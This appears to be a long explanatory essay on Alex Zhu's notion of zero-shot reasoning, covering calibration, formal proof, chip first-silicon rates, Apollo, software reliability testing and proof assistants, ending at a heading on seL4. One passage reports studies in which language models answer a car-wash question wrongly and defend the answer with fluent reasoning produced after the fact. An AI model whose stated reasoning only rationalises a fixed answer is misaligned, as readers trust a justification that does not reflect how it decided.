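# Zero-shot reasoning: getting complex new things right on the first attempt, and whether it can be formalised

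## What is zero-shot reasoning?

Zero-shot reasoning is the supposed ability to reason through something new and complicated, get it right on the first attempt, and have good reason to be confident in the result. Alex Zhu, a writer on the safety of artificial intelligence, coined the term in a 2018 post. He offered it as another way to frame the research programme he had been studying at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that then worked on the mathematical theory of reasoning and agency. Zhu argued that formal proof already gives a full account of this ability in mathematics and software, because a mechanical check can confirm that a new and intricate argument contains no false step. Nobody has a similar account for plans in the open world, such as building a rocket, and Zhu asked what it would take to produce one.

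Zero-shot reasoning raises an epistemological question about what could justify high confidence in something nobody has tried. Zhu came to the question from AI because he thought a system could not repeatedly improve itself safely without such reasoning. The notion applies to any reasoner, human or machine.

### The definition

Zhu defines zero-shot reasoning as the ability to perform arbitrarily novel and complex reasoning while having calibrated high confidence that the reasoning is sound. Because the problem is novel, the reasoner cannot rely on a record of similar cases. The complex problems Zhu has in mind involve what he calls conjunctive plans, which succeed only if every part does, so a few parts that are less reliable than they seemed can make the whole plan fail. The reasoner gets one attempt, without rehearsal or a chance to fix mistakes. It must also know how far to trust the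 result, since a correct first answer could be a lucky guess.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and frequency. If a person is calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims to which they assign 90% are true. Calibration alone can be easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about tomorrow. Zhu therefore wants confidence that is high as well as calibrated. This is hard to check on a first attempt, because calibration shows up only over many claims and an unprecedented launch is a single case. If an engineer gives a rocket a 99% chance of success and it explodes, she may be a careful judge who met the one case in a hundred, or she may be reckless. Her record on other projects helps less the more this one differs from them, so most of the justification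 for her confidence has to come from how she reached it.

The word "arbitrarily" cannot be taken quite literally. No reasoner can predict a fair coin toss, however long it thinks, and Zhu concedes in a footnote that the world's unpredictability limits how confident even an ideal reasoner could be. A workable reading is that the reasoner gets things right the first time when the available evidence settles them, and lowers its confidence when it does not.

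Zhu contrasts this with what people actually do, which he calls few-shot reasoning. They get a new and complex thing right after a few rounds of failure and correction, and they need more rounds when the problem is less like earlier ones. He acknowledges that people ship enormous software projects and send rockets to space, and that many of those plans were the first of their kind. But large programs always have critical bugs and security flaws, many spacecraft have exploded on the way up, and most entrepreneurs who succeed with one company fail with the next.

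Zhu illustrates the stronger ability with three tasks that a superintelligent zero-shot reasoner should manage with extremely high confidence. It could write an operating system as complex as Microsoft Windows in assembly language, the notation closest to a processor's own instructions, without serious bugs and without ever running the code. It could land a spacecraft on Mars after observing Earth for one day, without having built a spacecraft before. It could also amass a trillion dollars in three years.

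These tasks differ more than listing them together suggests. The operating system depends almost entirely on rules that people wrote down, and Zhu thinks humans could in principle already build it on the first attempt. They would prove that each component is correct and that the components work together, which would rule out whole classes of bugs, such as memory leaks, before the first run. The proofs would cover only what the programmers had thought to prove. The Mars landing needs physics, much of which also has a mathematical form, but the reasoner has only a day and must first find out which physics holds. Making a trillion dollars depends on what other people do, and they will react to the reasoner's actions. This task also fits the list poorly, because Zhu himself excludes running companies from the plans that ought to succeed without iteration, since companies iterate enormously.

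Zhu's evidence that zero-shot reasoning is possible comes from pure mathematics. A person can confidently prove or disprove a conjecture they have never attempted before by combining a small set of axioms in very novel ways. People make mistakes in proofs, but proof-checking software can remove nearly all of the doubt. This shows that people have the ability in mathematics, but leaves open whether it carries over to Mars.

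### The name

The name comes from machine learning. *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) defined zero-shot learning as recognising classes that were left out of the training examples. In the paper's method, a program first learns to predict general properties from raw data, then looks up which known thing has those properties. In one example, five yes-or-no properties describe an animal: furry, has a tail, breathes underwater, carnivorous, slow-moving. A dog is represented as (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). A program that has learned to detect fur and tails from pictures of other animals has a good chance of labelling a dog correctly without having trained on pictures of dogs, as long as its table of animals includes dogs.

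Palatucci and colleagues tested the idea on brain scans of nine people who were thinking about 60 different words. They trained the program on 58 words, asked it to match the two remaining scans to the two remaining words, and repeated this for every possible pair. The program was right 80.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, when it used word properties rated by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They also derived a lower bound on the chance of naming an unseen class correctly. The bound is the product of the probabilities that every property detector has learned well enough, that the detectors together make few enough mistakes, and that the nearest entry in the table is then the right one. This gives a kind of guarantee for a first answer about an unseen class, but the guarantee depends on the quality of the table.

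The "zero" in zero-shot learning counts examples. A program that errs on one unseen word in five is still a zero-shot learner, and a good one for its day. Zhu's zero-shot reasoning is about attempts, and it allows almost no error. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, objected to the name in the comments on Zhu's post. He wrote that getting something right in one try ought to be called "one-shot", because the zero in "zero-shot reasoning" doesn't refer to anything, as it refers to demonstrations in zero-shot learning. Zhu replied that he had gone back and forth between the two names and that "one-shot" probably made more sense to people outside machine learning. He meant zero failed attempts, with each failed attempt roughly equivalent to a demonstration.

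Dai has the better case on ordinary English usage, and the name has become more confusing since. But the reply has some merit. Builders learn about rockets from one that explodes, much as a classifier learns about dogs from labelled pictures, and a zero-shot reasoner does without that kind of help.

### Answering without examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used almost the same phrase in a different sense in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They gave problems to language models, programs that produce text by predicting plausible continuations, without including any worked examples in the prompt. The researchers then added the sentence "Let's think step by step" and measured the effect on two sets of math word problems. On MultiArith, one model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, the same model went from 10.4% without the sentence to 40.7% with it. "Zero-shot"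 here means only that the prompt contains no worked examples, so the term applies even though the model still got most of GSM8K wrong. Kojima and colleagues also found that the model sometimes reached the correct answer, continued through unnecessary steps and ended with a wrong one, whereas a reasoner in Zhu's sense would have known when it was done.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 illustrates the difference. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, recount that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that when a later test put the question to 53 models several times each, only five were consistently right. All of these models were zero-shot reasoners in the 2022 sense, because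 they were answering an unfamiliar question without examples, but most of them failed on the first attempt at a question a child could get right.

A correct first answer does not prove that a model reasoned correctly. Li and colleagues took seven models whose internal scores they could read and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. In every model, the preference for walking faded with distance along a similarly shaped curve for both trips. The need to bring the car shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but would have flattened it if that need had settled the question. One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving on all six phrasings of the car-wash question. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, so the shift was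 enough to produce the right answer, though distance still affected its score on a question where distance is irrelevant.

Li and colleagues therefore tested models on pairs of scenarios that differ by a tiny edit. In the car wash pair, the second question is whether to walk there to buy a gift card, in which case walking is fine. Their score is S = p_A − p_R, where p_A is how often the model picks the demanding option when the hidden requirement applies, and p_R is how often it picks that option when the requirement is removed. A model that always recommends driving scores zero. On 100 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the demanding option every time it was needed and 18% of the time when it was not, for a score of 0.82. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88, about level with the human raters at 0.87, although the human score is biased upward because the same ratings were used to select the items.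 The general claim that language models cannot do this was therefore out of date within months. The method is still useful, because testing whether a reasoner is right for the right reason requires changing the reason and checking whether the answer changes.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that the question first drew attention when Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently answered "walk" and justified it fluently. According to the paper, the answer comes first and the reasoning is then used to defend it. The case shows that fluency is poor evidence of soundness, though one confident error does not show bad calibration, since a calibrated reasoner also makes some.

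Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 similar tasks, each with an impossible premise buried among numbers that make the task look like a calculation. One model, GLM-5.1, noted the impossibility but carried out the task anyway in 44% of cases. Wu and colleagues selected tasks that models had failed, so the rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. When asked again without the misleading framing, models that had failed could often supply the relevant common sense, so in those cases they had the knowledge but nothing in the process required them to use it.

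### Skill and a standard of correctness

Better training may fix these problems, but Zhu argues that someone can be skilled at reasoning without having a formal notion of correct reasoning. His example is Newton, who was extremely good at mathematics but had no formal notion of what makes a proof correct. Newton's calculus gave right answers even though it relied on vanishingly small quantities that mathematicians could not justify rigorously until the nineteenth century. Zhu adds that he has met mathematicians who produce brilliant solutions but are prone to careless mistakes in them.

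A Stanford lecture on language models (2024) makes a related distinction between formal reasoning, which derives conclusions from axioms by the rules of logic, and informal reasoning, which uses intuition, experience and common sense. In most of the lecture, "reasoning" means the informal kind.

A formal system makes formal reasoning exact. It consists of a fixed language, some starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Here is a small one for addition. Write 0 for zero and S(x) for the number after x, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). There are two axioms: x + 0 = x, and x + S(y) = S(x + y). The only rule is that equals may replace equals. To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, start with S(0) + S(0). The second axiom turns this into S(S(0) + 0), and the first turns that into S(S(0)), which is 2. A proof is a list of lines like these, each of which is an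 axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A program can check the list by comparing patterns, without understanding numbers. The same check works for a proof of any length, even if nobody has seen a proof like it before.

Zhu thinks proof already captures zero-shot reasoning because novelty and complexity, which make human judgment less reliable, do not affect the proof checker.

A formal system is sound if everything one can prove in it is true, which holds when its axioms are true and its rules never lead from truth to falsehood. A checker cannot guarantee soundness by inspecting proofs. If we add the axiom 0 = S(0) to the little system above, the same program will approve a proof that 1 = 2. *Agent foundations*, an essay on how research into the theory of agents differs from both mathematics and science, describes the classical view that axioms and theorems need not reflect anything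 in reality to count as valid mathematics. A planner, however, needs axioms and theorems that do reflect reality. When Zhu speaks of confidence in the "soundness" of reasoning about a rocket, he means that the reasoning supports the conclusion about the actual rocket.

The car wash question shows what a checkable line of reasoning about the world might look like. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) states the question in axioms and works backwards from the goal of getting the car washed. Under these axioms, only a car wash can wash the car, and whatever washes the car must be in the same place as it. The car is currently with its owner, away from the car wash, so any acceptable plan has to move the car, and of the two options only driving does. Unlike the fluent case for walking, this argument has steps that a reader can inspect one at a time, and the conclusion no longer follows if the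 premise about location is removed. If a camera system is only 90% sure that the object is a car, the same method can carry that doubt into every later belief.

Somebody had to write those axioms and could have got them wrong. If a washing service will send a van to the house, the first axiom is false, and the derivation gives bad advice even though every step is valid.

Zhu expects a formal account of zero-shot reasoning in general to provide a framework in which an algorithm can verify whether a given line of reasoning is sound. For a plan, the algorithm would check whether it succeeds with high probability under plausible assumptions. Zhu says that complete certainty is impossible and that nobody is seeking it, and he considers it a common misconception that MIRI's work aims for it. Even in mathematics, one still has to trust the checking program and the axioms.

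It also explains why Zhu doubts that training alone would be enough. People can train an AI system to use abstractions and weigh uncertainty sensibly, but nothing guarantees how well it does either. He adds that there are too few examples of good general zero-shot reasoning to train on, so people could at best pass on their own half-formed notions. This argument from scarcity is weaker where a checker exists, because a learner can then propose its own arguments and find out which ones pass, without human examples, but there is no such checker for open-world plans.

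### What Zhu says is missing

Parts of an open-world plan already fall within formal systems, since rocket builders reason about software and Newtonian physics. The rest needs more than proof checking. Zhu lists four further aspects of reasoning that a complete account would have to formalise:

- Trustworthy abstractions: how to turn raw observation into a formal system such as Newtonian mechanics, and how to tell when that system applies.
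- Bounded rationality: what it means for a reasoner with limited computing power to have a calibrated estimate that a plan will succeed.
- Self-trust: how a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about can allow for its own faults, including broken hardware and bugs.
- Logical counterfactuals: how a reasoner that will in fact take one action can work out what would have followed from another.

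The entry on counterfactuals concerns a problem for programs that choose by proof. Suppose a deterministic program is choosing between A and B, and can prove from its own code that it will choose A. Assuming that it chooses B then leads to a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. So the program can prove both "if I choose B, I get a million dollars" and "if I choose B, I get nothing". Both statements are true only because the program never chooses B, so neither helps it decide. People manage to think about options they don't take, but a program that chooses by proof needs an explicit account of how to do this.

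Zhu doesn't claim the list is exhaustive. He points out that it resembles the list of technical problems in MIRI's agenda on agent foundations, the theory of what it is to be a system that reasons and acts.

### The argument from past successes

Zhu cites past successes as reason to think that aspects of zero-shot reasoning can be formalised. Over roughly the past century, people formalised first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and expected utility theory, which ranks risky options by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. They also formalised computation, information, causality and Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and laid theoretical foundations for reasoning with probabilities. More recently, Zhu says, MIRI formalised aspects of uncertainty about logical facts and advanced decision theory. He considers all the problems on MIRI's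 agenda tractable.

The precedents show that a vague notion can be made exact, and that a theory can come before the machine it describes. Alan Turing gave computation an exact definition in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. But the precedents include only notions that people succeeded in formalising, so they don't show how many others people failed to formalise. They are also separate pieces, and assessing a Mars landing would require most of them to work together.

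Dai thought Zhu's paragraph was too optimistic. He said that people are still very confused about what probabilities really are, and that they have made no progress on what he calls the apparent unformalisability of "actual" induction. This is the suspicion that any exact rule for learning from experience will rule out some possibilities that people can still describe and take seriously. He also said that decision theory had mostly stalled for about eight years, and that the MIRI paper Zhu cited did not seem to him a substantial advance on updateless decision theory, which he had originated.

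Zhu partly conceded the point, replying that by "substantial progress" he had meant real and useful progress, not a large fraction of what the task requires. He added that most of his examples dated from the early to middle twentieth century, and that at that rate the work might need at least another century. Dai was satisfied and saw no real disagreement left, but was still concerned that a paragraph listing only successes could mislead people new to the field.

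## How far do testing and careful review go on a first attempt?

A formal account of zero-shot reasoning would matter less if careful thought and thorough testing were already enough to get new things right the first time. Zhu accepts that they help a lot, and that a rocket would be far safer if a billion people searched its blueprint for edge cases and ways to break it. But he sees a difference in kind between searching very hard without finding an error and proving, under plausible assumptions, that the plan will work. Reviewers have blind spots, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot won't reveal the faults they all miss.

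### Small oversights in long plans

Zhu gives the example of a plan with 20 parts, all of which have to work. The planners put each part's chance of working at 99.9%, so they expect the whole plan to succeed with probability 0.999^20, or about 98%. They are right about 17 of the parts, but they have overlooked edge cases in the other three, each of which works only 80% of the time. The true chance of success is 0.999^17 × 0.8^3, or about 50%.

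Each overlooked part multiplies the plan's chance of success by about 0.8, however long the plan is. Long plans do worse because they have room for more oversights. Zhu says that with 100 parts the chance would fall close to zero, which is true if the oversights grow in proportion. With 15 weak parts in 100, the plan has about a 3% chance. With only three, it would succeed about 46% of the time. Zhu's conclusion therefore depends on reviewers missing a roughly constant share of the parts. That is plausible when every part is equally unfamiliar, and less so when many come from earlier projects.

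The multiplication also assumes that the parts fail independently. In practice one cause, such as a cold morning or a wrong unit of measurement, can make several parts fail together. If the three weak parts always failed on the same occasions, their 80% success rate would count only once, and the plan would succeed about 79% of the time. If no two parts ever failed on the same occasion, it would succeed only 38% of the time. The figure of "half the time" depends on independence, but Zhu's conclusion holds either way, because the plan's success rate must lie between 38% and 80%, far below the 98% that the planners expected.

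Expert review at Intel missed a fault like this in the Pentium processor, even though correct arithmetic mattered enormously to the company. The chip went on sale in 1993. The next year Thomas Nicely, a mathematician who was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers, noticed that his Pentium gave slightly wrong answers. The chip divided by looking up successive digits in a table, and five entries that it could reach held the wrong value. It computed 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would be wrong, and the affair cost it $475 million.

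Testing could have done better than review here. A random division had a one in nine billion chance of hitting the fault, so 27 billion of them would have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. A finished Pentium could do that many within a day, though testers would also need a reliable way to check the answers. Intel's testers found the bug in mid-1994, more than a year after the launch. Before manufacture they had only simulations, which ran far more slowly. Zhu reports that Intel now relies on formal verification, in which a program checks a proof that the design is correct. He also mentions that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, once accepted a paper claiming to prove a result and another claiming to prove its negation, so expert referees must have passed at least one bad proof.

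### How often chips work the first time

The chip industry has rare data on how often complex designs work on the first attempt. Engineers can simulate a chip for months, but they cannot rewire it once a factory has made it. If it has a serious fault, the company has to correct the design and pay for another production run, known as a respin. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and Wilson Research Group, a market research firm, regularly survey engineers about how their projects turned out.

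Harry Foster, Siemens' chief verification scientist, reported in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of respondents working on integrated circuits said their first silicon succeeded, compared with 14.4% in 2024. He had earlier put the historical figure at around 30% in an interview for Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. That article describes successful designs as functionally correct and manufacturable.

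The comparison with 30% is shaky because in 2024 Siemens stopped recruiting from industry lists and began using a company that supplies qualified participants. According to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, results since that change can't be compared directly with those of the 2007 to 2022 surveys. The same problem affects the 24% that SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* gives for 2022.

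The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same recruitment method, which makes the drop from 14.4% to 5% more credible. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on integrated circuits and the rest on FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is about 16 people, and sampling error would put the true share between 3% and 8%. But many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design, and Foster says the survey doesn't establish what caused the decline. Siemens also sells tools for finding design errors, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. In an account of an earlier edition, Siemens listed bias from stakeholders and from people who don't respond among the main threats to a valid survey.

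Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure zero-shot reasoning directly. It would count a small fault that needs a respin the same as a dead chip, and it would not measure how confident the engineers were. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another design-software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A team that expects to need a second attempt, and does need one, is well calibrated. The 5% is also a success rate among companies that can try again after a failure. Companies with only one chance might check for longer before sending a design to the factory.

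Still, the engineers already spend roughly half of their project time on verification, and few of their chips work first time. Zhu's arithmetic helps explain how competent engineers can get this result. If a chip had 100 blocks, each right 98.1% of the time independently of the others, about 14% of such chips would work first time. If the engineers were just as good at each block but the next generation had 155 blocks, only 5% would work first time, a fall of two thirds.

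Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips in which each block is correct, the formal checks pass and the software starts up in simulation, but the product fails because of how the pieces interact under real conditions. A planner who multiplies the reliabilities of the parts will often leave these interactions out. The specification can also be at fault. Schirrmeister attributed 70% of respins to design errors arising from changes in the specification, which he took to mean that somebody had misunderstood it. Checking won't catch such an error if the engineers doing it share the misunderstanding.

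### Was Apollo 11 a first attempt?

Some extremely complex projects have worked the first time. In July 1969 Apollo 11 landed two people on the Moon on the first try, using a rocket and spacecraft with millions of parts. Its success is evidence that plans in which many things must all go right are less hopeless on a first attempt than multiplying the odds of each step can make them look.

But NASA had rehearsed most of the mission. Astronauts in the Gemini programme had practised rendezvous and docking in Earth orbit, and robotic Surveyor craft had landed on the Moon. Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968. Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit the following March, and in May the crew of Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface and came back. The last part of the descent, the landing, the time on the surface and the take-off were still new for Apollo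 11.

These preparations included failures. Three astronauts died in a fire during a launch-pad test in January 1967, and NASA redesigned the capsule. Shortly before Apollo 11 flew, controllers in a simulation called off a landing unnecessarily because of a computer alarm, and afterwards they listed the alarms they could tolerate. When the computer raised related alarms during the real descent, the controllers told the crew to carry on. Apollo 11 was the first landing, but in Zhu's terms the programme was few-shot reasoning, because most of the failures and corrections had already happened.

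The maiden flight of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, in November 1967 is a better example of a first attempt. NASA had considered flying the stages one at a time, but it launched the complete rocket with every stage live, and the flight succeeded. However, engineers had already fired the stages on test stands, and on the second flight two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. The Soviet Union never fired the complete first stage of its own Moon rocket, the N1, on the ground, and all four launches failed. Two rockets are too few to settle the matter, but the contrast suggests that the Americans' first flight succeeded partly because they had tested the stages separately.

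Apollo's managers made a first attempt manageable by rehearsing so that less of it was new. This works only if the rehearsals resemble the real attempt and can fail without ending the programme. People disagree about whether these conditions will hold for a first critical try in AI, meaning the first attempt where people could not recover from failure.

### What failure-free testing can establish

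The length of a failure-free test limits how low a failure rate it can demonstrate. If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with rate r would complete it at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the tester needs about 3/r hours without a failure.

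| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Regulators demanded the failure rate in the last row, below one in a billion per hour, for some civil aircraft equipment (Littlewood and Strigini, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011). This requirement had prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), in which they concluded that nobody could demonstrate such reliability before a system went into service. They found that combining testing, redundancy and arguments from good engineering practice supported stronger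 claims than any of these alone, but often still fell short by several orders of magnitude.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also published in 1993. For a system that should fail in only one out of a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

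Butler and Finelli then asked whether fixing bugs along the way would help. In an earlier experiment, testers had removed six bugs from a program, and its probability of failing on a given input had dropped below one in a thousand. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the aircraft standard, and that finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years.

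The case for backups as a way round the limit depends on assuming that they fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one execution in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one execution a second, the system then has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without the assumption of independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

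Independence therefore matters much more for backups than it does in Zhu's example. Shared causes of failure help a little when every part has to work, because the failures overlap, but they can entirely remove the protection that backups provide. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than independence would predict. Testers could try to measure how often versions fail together, but showing that this is rare enough would require the same impossibly long tests that the backups were meant to avoid.

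The limit is less severe for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could see the expected first failure in 16 days. A plan carried out only once, such as landing on Mars, is an extreme case. The same reasoning that gave 3/r hours gives 3/p trials for a failure probability of p, so 3,000 clean simulated landings would support a claim of 99.9% reliability, provided that the simulation accurately represented a landing on Mars. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct. Real attempts build confidence more slowly. One successful launch rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above 95%.

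Untestable systems can still be reliable. Butler and Finelli warned that disasters were almost certain to become more frequent without major changes in design and verification. This has not happened in air travel, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls scheduled flights remarkably safe. Engineers may well have achieved reliability that they could not demonstrate beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini reject the conclusion, drawn by some practitioners, that the limit is a reason to stop asking for numbers at all. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what people can show, because it depends on the system and the evidence.

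### Starting from evidence of correctness

A failure-free record does not by itself support long forecasts. If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the system then runs for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is exactly one half. To be more confident than that, she needs some other reason to trust the system.

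Reviews, careful development and proofs can supply evidence that software is correct. Littlewood and Strigini argue that such evidence bears on whether the software has no faults at all, and does little to establish any particular failure rate above zero. Fault-free software will not fail through a fault of its own however long it runs, so evidence of correctness can support forecasts that cover a much longer period than the test.

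Suppose the assessor is 90% sure at the outset that the software is fault-free, and assumes the worst about the other 10%. Let x be the chance that faulty software would get through n hours without failing. After a clean run of n hours, the chance of a failure in the next n hours is

0.1x(1 − x) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

This is largest when x is about 0.49, where it is only 2.6%, because very unreliable software would already have failed and very reliable software would probably keep working. The assessor can therefore be at least 97% sure that the software will work for another n hours, compared with 50% for someone who relied on the test alone.

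Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, developed ways to combine the two kinds of evidence. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation. Bishop and colleagues applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises as "confidence bootstrapping". A company deploys in stages to limit the early risk, and safe operation at each stage supports a stronger prediction for the next. This is a sensible way to manage risk, but it requires more than one stage. On a first attempt there are no hours of failure-free operation to learn from, so the assessor has only the 90% she started with.

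She may also be overrating her tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a nuclear power plant's safety system and found that treating tests as independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. A thousand similar tests may all miss the same fault. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the earlier evidence is weak, a cautious assessor can become less confident as more tests succeed. A very long run of successes is consistent with reliable software, but also with unreliable software whose tests tend to give the same result, and an assessor who assumes the worst has to give the second explanation more and more weight.

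The starting confidence needs just as much scrutiny. Strigini imagines that nine in ten newly certified airliner models have an accident on one flight in ten million, as claimed, while the tenth has one on every hundred flights. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of 0.9 × 10^−7 + 0.1 × 10^−2, or about one in a thousand. Almost all of this risk comes from the 10% chance that the safety analysis is wrong, so improving the claimed figure to one in a billion would barely change it. A backup argument would help more. If the engineers could show that the accident rate would be no worse than one in 10,000 even if their main analysis were wrong, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

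Machine-checked proof is an obvious way to justify more than 90% confidence, but quantifying the confidence it justifies requires knowing how often proofs fail in practice. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a system later turned out to be false.

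## How does formal proof make code and theorems right before they are tried?

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal system and checking the proofs. Zhu mentions Coq, since renamed Rocq, and others include Lean and Isabelle. He thinks these tools can make people extremely confident that a proof has no errors, however novel or complex it is. How confident they should be depends on how the checking works and on what has gone wrong in software that people had proved correct. Researchers have since gathered some of the evidence that Littlewood and Strigini found missing in 2011.

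### How a proof assistant works

The user begins by typing a statement. In the earlier system for addition, with the axioms x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), the statement might be that 0 + n = n for every number n. Neither axiom gives this directly, and testing cannot establish it because there are infinitely many numbers to test.

The user then enters a command, called a tactic, to prove the statement by induction. This means proving it for 0 and proving that if it holds for some number k, it also holds for the next one. The assistant displays these as two smaller goals. The first, 0 + 0 = 0, is the first axiom with x set to 0. For the second, the user may assume that 0 + k = k and must show that 0 + S(k) = S(k). The second axiom turns 0 + S(k) into S(0 + k), and the assumption turns that into S(k). No goals remain, so these few lines prove the statement for every number.

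Tactics can be complicated programs that search through many possible steps, but the user doesn't have to trust them. In Lean, a tactic has to produce a proof that spells out every step, and a small separate program called the kernel checks each step against the rules. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects the proof. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a search program or a language model came up with the steps.

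This is why the length and novelty of a proof hardly matter. Suppose human referees overlook one wrong step for every 10,000 they read. In a proof of 200,000 steps, they would miss about 20 errors, while a correct kernel would miss none. The kernel might have a bug, but that risk does not compound with each step, as the risks do in Zhu's 20-part plan. Experts can also study one small program much more closely than they could study every proof it checks.

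The trusted base of a theorem includes the kernel, the axioms, the compiler that builds the kernel, and the hardware that runs it. Somebody also has to read the statement and decide whether it matches what they meant. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring its output to be in ascending order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does.

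### A correct proof about the wrong numbers

Binary search is a standard way to find an entry in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle entry. If it is too small, the program discards it and everything before it, and if it is too large, the program discards it and everything after it. This continues until the program finds the entry or has nothing left to search. Two variables, low and high, mark the ends of the part that remains, and each round starts by computing

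mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down.

The usual proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and remains true after every round. Here the invariant is that if the entry is in the list, it lies between positions low and high, inclusive. This holds at the start because these positions span the whole list. When the middle entry is too small, everything before it must be too small, so moving low up to mid + 1 cannot exclude the entry. The same argument works for high. Each round discards at least the middle entry, so the search must end, and if it ends with no positions left, the entry is not in the list.

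The proof also assumes that mid, the average of low and high, lies between them. This is always true of ideal integers, which have no size limit, but an ordinary integer in the programming language Java cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Suppose someone searches a list of 1.5 billion entries for one near the end. In the second round, low is 750,000,000 and high is 1,499,999,999. Their sum should be 2,249,999,999, but Java computes −2,044,967,297 and halves it to −1,022,483,648. The list has no entry at that position, so the program crashes.

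In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) describes putting this bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. As a student, he had watched Jon Bentley dissect a faulty binary search in class. Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a version with the same bug, which he had proved correct and then tested. The bug went unnoticed for two decades because it appears only in lists of more than about a billion entries, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book.

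One repair is to compute mid as low + (high − low) / 2. For integers of unlimited size, this gives the same answer, and no intermediate result exceeds high. Bloch's original fix for C and C++ was faulty because the C standard leaves the result of an overflowing sum undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after an engineer at Nokia pointed this out.

Bloch concluded that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it correct. In a binary search quiz in Communications of the ACM, readers could refute each faulty version with one failing case, but they needed an argument to show that the sixth version was correct. Bentley had both an argument and tests, but his argument assumed that integers could be arbitrarily large, which was not true on his computer. In a proof assistant that models Java's integers, he would have had to prove that low + high never exceeds 2,147,483,647. That is false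 for long lists, so he could not have finished the proof without changing the formula or stating a limit on the length of the list.

### The seL4 kernel

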